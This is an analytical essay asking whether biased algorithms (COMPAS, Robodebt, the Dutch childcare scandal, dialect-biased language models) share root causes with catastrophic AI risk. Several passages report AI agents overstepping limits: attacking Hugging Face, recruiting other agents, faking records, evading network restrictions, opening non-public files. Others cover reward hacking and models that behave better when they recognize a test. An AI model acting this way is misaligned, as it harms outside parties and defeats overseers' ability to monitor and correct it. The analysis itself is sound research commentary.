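People who know the evidence well still disagree about how alarming the incident was. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. This suggests better instructions can prevent a lot of misbehavior, but the evidence comes from the company's own tests and doesn't show that the models' goals changed.

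### Is agency a new cause or an amplifier?

Agency may be a new cause of harm, in which case biased classifiers provide no evidence about it. Or it may amplify an old cause, in which case biased classifiers are evidence about the choice of target but not about what a system does with that target.

The July incident supports parts of both. If OpenAI had trained a classifier on the same flawed results, it would have learned to predict which attempts would pass, and it would not have endangered Hugging Face. So agency was necessary for the harm. The flawed rewards were probably necessary too, or at least made the harm much more likely, because they had strengthened the habit of looking for forbidden routes. Fixing the impossible tasks might have prevented this attack but left the habit in place, so the rewards are a better candidate by the test for a root cause.

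OpenAI apparently made the same kind of mistake as the maker of the hospital tool, which is enough to reject the claim that bias cases are irrelevant.

But agency also added new kinds of behavior, so "amplifies" is too weak a word. Even a much more powerful version of the hospital tool would not look for a way around its instructions, recruit help or fake its records. The experiments suggest that these behaviors don't depend in any simple way on a bad measure. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment without a flawed reward, and Anthropic's researchers removed most of the misalignment while leaving the flawed reward in place.

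Bias cases therefore support only the first step of the loss-of-control argument, and they cover only one way for a system to acquire a wrong goal. The agent that collected useless keys learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. How much a bad target adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on the later steps. After July 2026, the most useful evidence about those steps would be whether agents like these will accept correction when it prevents them from getting the result they are after.

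## Is opacity the same problem in both?

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret, because the model is too complicated for even its builders to follow, or because it behaves differently when observed, which makes tests misleading. Secrecy did harm in some criminal justice scoring cases, and disclosure or a simpler model would have prevented most of it. Complexity and misleading behavior played a small part in the famous bias cases but matter much more for advanced AI.

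*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that transparency was a core concern in both AI ethics and AI safety. But according to a language model's ratings, 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. So the two fields could easily have different problems in mind when they discuss transparency.

### A secret formula

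Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

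Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check his score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him. The justices pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how often police had arrested him, and could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. They also required future reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

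Checking the answers does not show what the formula does with them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem." The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

It is less clear that secrecy harmed Loomis. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If so, publishing the formula would not have changed Loomis's sentence, although nobody can verify the judge's claim.

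Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a stronger complaint from Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. In 2016, after he had served 26 years, a parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had not had a disciplinary infraction in ten years. A staff member had answered "yes" instead of "no" when asked whether he had notable disciplinary issues, but without the formula nobody could tell whether that one answer affected his score. Rodríguez worked it out by comparing reports with other prisoners. When a staff member changed the same answer for one of them, that man's score fell from 8 to 1.

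Secrecy nearly stopped Rodríguez from proving that the wrong answer mattered, though it did not cause that answer. He did prove it, and a staff member agreed in writing that the answer should change, but Rodríguez still went before the board again in January 2017 with the old score. Publishing the formula would have removed the obstacle to proving that the error mattered, but not the obstacle to getting it corrected.

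### A simpler model that worked as well

COMPAS's secret formula, which used 137 facts about a defendant, predicted reoffending only slightly better than a simple formula that used two, age and number of previous convictions (Dressel and Farid 2018, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*). Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people recruited online to predict who would reoffend from short descriptions of real defendants. These people were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Other researchers repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people in three other datasets. This weakens the comparison with untrained people, but not the finding about the two-fact formula.

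The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for models that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an entire model in three rules. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses; or
- of any age with more than three earlier offenses.

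On the data from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica used, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS. A computer found the rules by searching for the list that minimizes

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes like the one in Rodríguez's report. Suppose staff enter 1% of answers wrongly. With 130 answers, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With three answers, the chance is about 3%, and the defendant can check them all.

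Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She had worked on many problems in health care, criminal justice and energy and had not found one that needed a black box. COMPAS would be an easy case for such a law because, judging by Northpointe's documentation, its formula would be readable if the company published it.

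Transparency would not fix the unequal error rates, which follow from the difference in base rates. Rudin, Wang and Coker found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that a model based only on age is as unfair as COMPAS by the standard ProPublica used.

Knowing what goes into a score can do little to help the person being scored, as a case in Louisiana shows. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built a tool called TIGER to decide which prisoners needed classes and counseling. ProPublica reported most of the factors it considers, which include work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations. Under a 2024 law, prisoners whom TIGER rates as a moderate or high risk cannot ask the parole board for release. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, lost his parole hearing because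 of this rule. In 2021, a man with the same score and a similar record won release from the board. Publishing every detail of the formula would show Alexander exactly why he was denied a hearing, but the law would still bar him from having one.

Secrecy matters for catastrophic risk mainly because it stops outsiders from intervening. The public knows little about models that AI companies have not released, such as the research model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI, which had that model on its own computers and faced no trade secrecy, still did not foresee what it would do.

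### A model nobody can read

A modern language model contains billions of parameters. Some companies publish all of them. Anyone can then run the model, but reading these numbers doesn't show why it gives a particular answer.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a fault in six models whose parameters are public. When a text was in African American English, a dialect that more than 30 million people speak, the models were more likely to continue it in standard English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were among the strongest triggers. Nobody could have seen this fault by looking at the parameters, so the researchers had to test for it. They then found the layers most responsible through causal tracing, which means altering a model's internal activity and watching how the output changes. Adjusting the activity in those layers reduced the fault. This is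 real progress in reading models, but the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for. A developer worried about an unknown goal in a powerful system has a harder job because they don't know what to look for.

Interpretability research has also only partly explained commercial models. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published detailed traces of how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at its answers, but wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not fully explain the agents' behavior, even from the agents' own messages and written reasoning.

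Complexity did much less harm in the famous bias cases. COMPAS is probably quite simple. The hospital tool's fault was its label, which would have been just as wrong in a simple model. Complexity may have mattered most at Amazon, whose engineers could not be sure that deleting the offending words had removed the bias from their hiring tool.

Opacity can hide faults in classifiers. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable," which appeared on some of the images. The word referred to the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient. She argues that a readable model would have exposed this at once.

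Rudin also objects to the usual compromise of keeping the black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even when the two agree, the second may rely on different features. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an explanation could attribute someone's high score to their being Black when the original model never used race.

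The two fields most clearly need the same tools when opacity comes from complexity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that watching what a system does may not be enough to detect deception or some forms of discrimination. Two lending models might reject the same applicants, one because of their debts and the other because it had inferred their race. Someone who thinks only the second model discriminates has to look inside the models to tell them apart.

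But Rudin's solution, using readable models instead of black boxes, works only for biased classifiers. Her claim that readable models are just as accurate is most convincing for data that fit in a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and arrests, so a court that uses a black box usually had a readable alternative. AI companies currently have no readable model that can write software or prove theorems as well as their black boxes can. A law that forbids black boxes wherever a readable model does equally well would therefore not affect the most capable systems.

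### Training that removes what people can see

A model can also mislead people when its formula is public and nobody is lying. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted an old method from the study of language, in which psychologists play recordings of the same content in two dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like. The researchers gave 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, texts such as tweets in African American English and in standard English. They then measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. In one set of texts the two versions had the same meaning, and the texts never mentioned race.

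The researchers compared the results with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes going back to 1933. For GPT-2 and two other older models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect included "ignorant," "lazy" and "stupid," which were also among the top five in the surveys of 1933 and 1951. Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. When asked directly about African Americans, most of the models gave more positive answers than people had in any of the surveys.

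The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, meaning people's preferences between answers. All of their strongest associations were positive when the question mentioned race and negative when it only used the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hides the models' racism without reducing it. These two models were also newer and larger than most of the others, which makes it harder to know how much of the contrast came from the feedback.

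The dialect also affected the models' decisions. Across 84 occupations, the models were less likely to link speakers of the dialect with any job, and least likely to link them with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or psychologist. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply reacting to unusual writing. However, the decisions were artificial and based on very little information. An employer would normally also give a model a résumé, and the experiment doesn't show how much the dialect would matter then.

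Later work has found similar bias elsewhere. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgments about housing in four varieties of English, two of them Nigerian, and found that both race and the prestige of the dialect mattered. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias got worse when researchers told the model which dialect it was reading. Hofmann and colleagues had named the speakers' race rather than their dialect, so both results can be right. Still, developers have evidently not removed every visible form of the prejudice.

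The same study tested whether training could remove the bias. Training helped with some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, the setting most like a simple test, but the improvement was unreliable when the model was given tweets in both dialects together.

Feedback may even increase the prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often preferred the standard version. If so, training improves how a model talks about Black people but also teaches it to disfavor the dialect some of them write in.

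### Covert bias and models that recognize a test

Safety researchers have a similar worry about dangerous behavior. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often showed evaluation awareness, meaning it identified the situation as a test. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less likely, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside the tests.

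The two findings are alike because training acts only on behavior that developers notice. A person who rates chatbot answers will mark down an insult about Black people, but will not notice that the model suggests slightly worse jobs to people who use a certain grammar, because the pattern shows up only when someone compares many answers. Similarly, a developer can penalize only the rule-breaking that turns up in tests. In both cases the visible symptom goes away, but its absence is weak evidence that the cause is gone.

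The two problems differ in whether the model has to know anything about the test. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an early version of their paper, Hofmann and colleagues wrote that human feedback improves models' "ability to hide racist attitudes." In the published version, they wrote only that feedback obscures those attitudes, which is more accurate. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the models were hiding anything. They had learned one response to questions about race and another to a dialect, and they did not need to know that anyone disapproved of the second response.

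Covert bias is much easier to investigate than a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test. Once researchers know that dialect matters, they can repeat the test as often as they like and get similar results. A model that recognizes one test can recognize the next and invalidate its results too, and a more capable model may be better at recognizing tests.

The more tests a model recognizes, the more their results can understate how often it breaks rules. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2% of tests, the measured rate will be 9.8%. If it recognizes 20.6%, the measured rate will be about 7.9%, which is a fifth too low but still alarming. If it recognizes 95%, the measured rate will be only 0.5%, and running more of the same tests won't correct the error. The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the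 model recognizes tests at random and always says so in its reasoning, though a real model might recognize more tests than it mentions.

Researchers know about evaluation awareness mainly from models' written reasoning, and the investigators of the July attack relied on it for most of what they learned about the agents' motives. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This could have happened for innocent reasons, but the change makes it harder to rule out that Astra conceals its aims. Research on dialect bias faces no comparable loss, because it compares models' answers and doesn't rely on their written reasoning.

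### Does opacity cause harm or only delay its discovery?

One objection is that opacity does no harm by itself. The hospital tool did harm because of its label, and opacity only hid the fault until Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the data. On this view, opacity prolongs harm but is not a root cause.

This is largely right for the hospital tool. The first sick patients it passed over would have missed out even if the label had been public, unless someone had read it and objected before the hospital started using the tool. Opacity probably explains why many later patients were passed over. Gender Shades tested companies' products without inside access, by submitting photographs and counting the mistakes.

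But delay can make the harm worse when a system's results feed back into its data. PredPol, a company that sells software for predicting where crimes will happen, kept its method largely secret for years. After it published a general description in 2016, outside researchers rebuilt the software. Washington Monthly reports that they showed it could keep sending police to areas where they had already recorded a lot of crime, even if crime was spread evenly across the city. The extra police would then record more crime there, which would seem to confirm the prediction. The bias began in the data, and the data would have become more biased the longer nobody noticed.

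Secrecy can also send critics after the wrong fault. ProPublica reported that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores even after accounting for criminal record, age and sex. That analysis assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line, as Northpointe's documentation indicated. When Rudin and colleagues partly reconstructed the formula, the line appeared to bend, in which case the conclusion about race doesn't follow. Their reconstruction depends on assumptions that only Northpointe could check. (The unequal error rates are a separate finding and do not depend on the shape of the line.)

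The objection is weakest against misleading behavior, which can be part of why people decide to use a system. An employer who asks a chatbot what it thinks of African Americans and gets a friendly answer may decide that it is safe to use for screening applicants. A company that sees almost no rule-breaking in its tests may give an agent access to more of its computers. In both cases, someone checked for the fault before deployment, and the reassuring result helped cause the later harm.

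## Did weak accountability cause the harm, and is it at work in AI laboratories?

Weak accountability caused much of the harm in two government scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia. Officials in both countries were warned that their systems were treating people unlawfully, but they kept using them for years because nobody with the power to stop them did. AI laboratories also face few outside requirements to explain or correct their systems, or to pay for the harm those systems cause. But they face different pressures, and in 2026 they sometimes stopped voluntarily.

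### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare benefit from the tax administration. To decide which claims to check, officials used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as a risk classification model, which scored each application by how likely it was to be inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported Amnesty's finding that applicants without it got higher risk scores.

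The tax administration also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). A junior minister later admitted that officials had listed people for a "non-Western appearance," especially young men with expensive possessions (Boztas, *'Non-Western appearance' trigger for tax office fraud listing*, 2022). Being on the blacklist raised a parent's score in the childcare model, so some of the model's bias came from officials' prejudice.

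A high score flagged a family for attention but did not decide its case. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each. Parents could go to court, but the country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against them. The head of the data protection authority called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness," according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

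There were warnings, including at a daycare center in Almere where half the parents had lost their subsidy, almost all of them from foreign backgrounds (DutchNews.nl, 2019). A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records on parents with two nationalities. The tax administration should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020).

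A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in 2021, but Rutte later formed another.

Deleting the citizenship question from the model would have removed one source of discrimination, but it would not have emptied the blacklist, made officials withdraw false accusations or changed how the courts ruled. Honest answers to parliament, or a court willing to side with the parents, could have stopped the demands for money whatever the model's inputs were. Weak accountability is therefore a better candidate for the root cause than the model.

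However, the resignation and the fines that followed do not seem to have changed much, which suggests that punishing an organization once does not make it accountable. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority wrote that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In 2025 the authority questioned whether about half of the tax administration's algorithms were lawful. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, notes that the tax administration considers this exaggerated.

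### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover what the government thought were welfare overpayments. A recipient's entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government could demand money back.

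In an invented example, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit. The system divides her $13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the system calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. Averaging would create no false debt for someone who earned $500 every fortnight, so the error fell on people with irregular work.

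Average income was therefore a proxy, and a bad one. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who advised the official inquiry, points out that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. But unlike the makers of the hospital tool that used cost as a proxy for illness, the government had good evidence from the start that its proxy was inaccurate. In 2014, the department that designed the scheme found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those it calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

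The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency to recipients, who had to show that a debt didn't exist, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains. To do so, they might need payslips from years earlier. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reported that officials had wanted to raise as many cases in a week as the department usually raised in a year. That target left staff little time to check them.

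The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the class action that settled the matter. A later government put the number of victims above 500,000. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme* recounts that mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices testified at the inquiry.

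### Who knew, and when

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's summary of its findings shows that the government had many chances to stop the scheme.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, responded by removing references to averaging from its proposal. Cabinet received a version stating that officials would not change how they assessed income. The commission found that one official had set out to mislead Cabinet.

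Public criticism intensified at the end of 2016, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then handed it over with a false explanation that the scheme had changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's published report relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers and officials kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

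In March 2017 a tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt. The government did not appeal the ruling, but it did not apply it to anyone else. It had hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to review the scheme. The head of Human Services decided that the consultants should not deliver their nearly finished report, and the commission inferred that she thought the report's criticisms would damage the department and herself.

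The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, which would have prevented an enormous amount of hardship. Instead, the scheme continued for almost three more years. Australia had an ombudsman, a tribunal, a privacy regulator and government lawyers throughout, so it did not lack institutions to check the scheme. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called their failure to hinder it disheartening and blamed public servants' eagerness to help ministers "on a quest for savings," as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes her. The scheme did not produce those savings, and AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts its eventual cost to the government at about A$565 million.

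### A scandal without machine learning

Robodebt divided one number by another and involved no machine learning. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system."

The Dutch model scored people and the Australian system did simple arithmetic, but the two scandals unfolded in much the same way. Officials were under pressure to find fraud or save money, warnings had no effect, appeals did not end the practice, and it took a long time for anyone in charge to admit the fault. Since such different technologies led to similar harm, the technology was probably not the main cause, which supports the view that weak accountability is the deeper one.

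The opposite reading is that we learn little about AI from a cause as general as weak accountability. Unaccountable organizations also run bad prisons and unsafe mines. If weak accountability explains those failures too, a biased welfare system is no better evidence about AI laboratories than a mining accident.

Both readings are partly right. A general cause can still be a real one, just as poor hygiene causes many different infections. Automation also mattered in Robodebt, because it let a few officials make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The royal commission called automation and the removal of human staff "a key factor" in the harm. But, as the second reading holds, two governments' concealment of warnings is mostly evidence about governments under pressure to cut spending. Extending the lesson to private companies that build advanced technology requires evidence from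 such companies.

### Accidents at Uber, Tesla and IBM

Some of that evidence is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), first presented at a workshop in 2020. Raji and Dobbe started from a well-known list of technical safety problems, published by Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, that sorts accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. They matched real failures to the list's categories and asked whether the categories explained them.

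One category is safe exploration, which means preventing harm while a system is still learning. Uber's fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 appears to fit, since the company was testing its car on public roads to collect data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, put more weight on the operator, who was supposed to be watching the road but had been looking at a phone, than on the software's failure to identify the woman crossing, which was the focus of much of the press coverage. Uber's managers could review recordings of their operators and correct bad habits, but they rarely did, and the NTSB named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

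A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 involved a similar gap between a safeguard and its use. The car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so it did not brake. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, so the car technically had what engineers call safe interruptibility. But the driver had come to rely on Autopilot, and Tesla's check on drivers' attention, which monitored how they handled the steering wheel, did not work well.

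Raji and Dobbe's third example concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly is too expensive or difficult. A cancer center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law kept Watson from learning from patients' records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved an important new drug based on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, Watson did not change its advice on lung cancer. The center shut the program down before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients.

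Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely blame such failures on a technical malfunction, and that the usual causes are bad interactions between a system, its users and the organization around it. This fits the Uber and Tesla cases well but Watson less well, because Watson used guidelines as a proxy for patient records, and more diligent managers could not have made it learn from four patients. Three chosen cases also cannot show which causes are usual. When a crash requires both a blind spot in the software and an inattentive driver, removing either would have prevented it, so calling one the cause is partly a choice.

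There is still a good reason for the NTSB's choice. A fix to Uber's software would have prevented accidents involving people who cross away from a crosswalk, while an alert operator would have prevented many kinds of accident, including ones nobody had thought of. Safety culture is therefore the better root cause by the test of preventing similar harms. But that conclusion depends on a person being able to see the danger and having time to act. An operator can take the wheel of a car more easily than supervisors can follow hundreds of agents exchanging messages, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

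### What makes organizations give up a harmful system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 of them, the owner or a public authority gave up the system in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented and varied cases, so this 60% doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed, and comparing the cases is more useful.

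Most of the abandoned systems ended because the organization that built or used them decided to stop, usually after public criticism. Oregon's child welfare department worked for four years on a tool for screening child abuse reports, then dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. The Gender Shades audit of face software helped persuade several organizations to suspend its sale or use. Private complaints achieved much less. Johnson and colleagues had to rely on public documents, so they could have missed other motives, such as cost or shareholder pressure.

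Courts also ended some systems, but took much longer. Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's hours of home care, and it took three years to get rid of it. The state paid $460,000 to three people who sued, while hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. In Idaho, where a faulty formula had reduced assistance for disabled people, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. (A Dutch court banned one of the 40 systems, but that was SyRI, a different fraud detector from the childcare model.)

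Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organizations used on other people. Customers usually know they are dealing with an algorithm and can complain or leave. A welfare recipient may not know the algorithm exists and can't take her claim to another government. Brauner and Chan also observe that the people most affected by welfare systems have had little say in automating them.

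Even after a successful campaign, most system owners did not correct old decisions, and few paid compensation, although the Dutch government gave €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused. Companies that sold a system to a government rarely paid anything. PredPol, the crime-prediction company, lost the Los Angeles police as a customer, changed its name a month later and kept selling its system.

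AI laboratories are closer to the consumer companies because they have millions of customers and a lot of press attention, so they should respond faster than a tax office. But publicity works only after someone has noticed the harm, and the victims may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Evidence that the same cause operates at frontier developers

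Anthropic had voluntarily pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped that pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

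Anthropic, which has always presented itself as unusually cautious, made its caution depend on its position in the race. This is the clearest evidence for Brauner and Chan's argument about competition. It is also evidence of weak accountability in the strict sense, because Anthropic could change its pledge without a regulator's approval and nobody could sue to enforce the old version.

Anthropic has a serious argument for its decision. If one company pauses while the others continue, the most advanced models will come from whoever cares least about safety, and the pause may not reduce the danger. An honest policy may also be better than a promise the company would break under pressure. Anyone who defends the decision this way also concedes that competition drives it, and every laboratory can make the same argument about the others.

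The second piece of evidence involves OpenAI, one of whose agents opened non-public Australian Medicare files in June 2026. The Australian government received a report about it in September. How serious the delay was depends on when OpenAI discovered the access. If it knew in June, it left the government uninformed for about three months. If it found out much later, the fault lay more in its monitoring than in its candor. Either way, the people with the most at stake depended on the company to find the problem and tell them, as Robodebt's victims depended on officials who had the legal advice.

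### Evidence against

OpenAI's other conduct in the same months doesn't look much like Robodebt. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. On September 20, an agent in training got around network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and within days announced a much wider pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

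Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This is stronger evidence than the training pauses, because OpenAI withheld a product before it had hurt any customers, during intense competition with Anthropic and Google.

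The Australian government knew in 2014 that its calculations were usually wrong but kept using them until 2019. OpenAI reacted to bad results within days or weeks. These facts do not fit the simple claim that laboratories ignore warnings because nobody holds them accountable.

But accountability is a duty, and OpenAI made these pauses voluntarily. It decided what to pause, what counted as an adequate safeguard and when to start again. It also acted after a very public embarrassment, as one would expect from the study of abandoned algorithms, and fear of new laws may have contributed. Voluntary pauses can do a lot of good, but they last only as long as the company wants them to. They will be tested when stopping is expensive, the danger is hard for outsiders to see and a rival is about to overtake the company.

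### Savings targets and races

The motives of a welfare agency and an AI company can be compared with a simple model. An organization that looks only at its own costs will delay a risky system if

s × Δp × D > C

D is the damage the system might do, Δp is how much the delay reduces the chance of that damage, s is the share of the damage the organization would pay for, and C is what the delay costs the organization.

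Suppose a delay costs a company $2 billion and cuts the chance of $100 billion in damage by five percentage points. The expected benefit to everyone is $5 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. If the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, though, its own expected benefit is $1 billion, and it releases the system. (All these figures are invented.)

Welfare agencies and AI laboratories both bear only a small share of the harm they cause. Australian officials did not pay the false debts themselves, and an AI company doesn't automatically pay for harm its agents do to others. Weak accountability is the strongest part of the shared-cause argument.

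They differ in C. For the Australian government, stopping meant giving up savings that turned out to be imaginary, and no other government would have gained from its caution. It could have ended the harm completely on its own. For a laboratory, most of the cost of a delay may come from losing customers and researchers to rivals. If the rivals waited too, the cost in the example might fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and the company would delay even though it still bore only a fifth of the damage. Coordination between companies can therefore help in a way that coordination between governments could not have helped in the welfare cases.

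The people exposed to harm also differ. Welfare recipients can't leave, are often poor and have trouble getting their complaints heard. When Robodebt's victims complained publicly, the government released personal information about some of them to journalists. Companies that an AI agent attacks have lawyers and security staff, and governments take notice of them. This should make laboratories more accountable for medium-sized harms to powerful victims than agencies are for small harms to many people with little power.

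### Would liability work faster the second time?

The Robodebt class action recovered money for hundreds of thousands of people, but it is not an encouraging precedent. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, almost six years after the scheme began. The settlement confirmed that the government would withdraw the debts and refund what it had taken, and added A$112 million, which was largely in place of interest and included legal costs. The judge doubted that such a case could have gone ahead unless a law firm had taken it on without a guarantee of payment.

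The strongest claim was that the government had kept other people's money, a claim that required no proof of carelessness. The judge thought the negligence claims were weak and doubted that the government had owed welfare recipients a legal duty of care. A company whose servers an AI agent had damaged would need a different kind of claim, because the laboratory would not be holding its money. The company might have to prove that the laboratory was careless with a technology that has few settled standards of care.

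Proof would also be difficult. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, the royal commission used its power to demand documents and question officials, and found concealment and deliberate deception. A lawsuit against a laboratory would also depend on internal records, and a settlement could end the case before anyone outside had read them.

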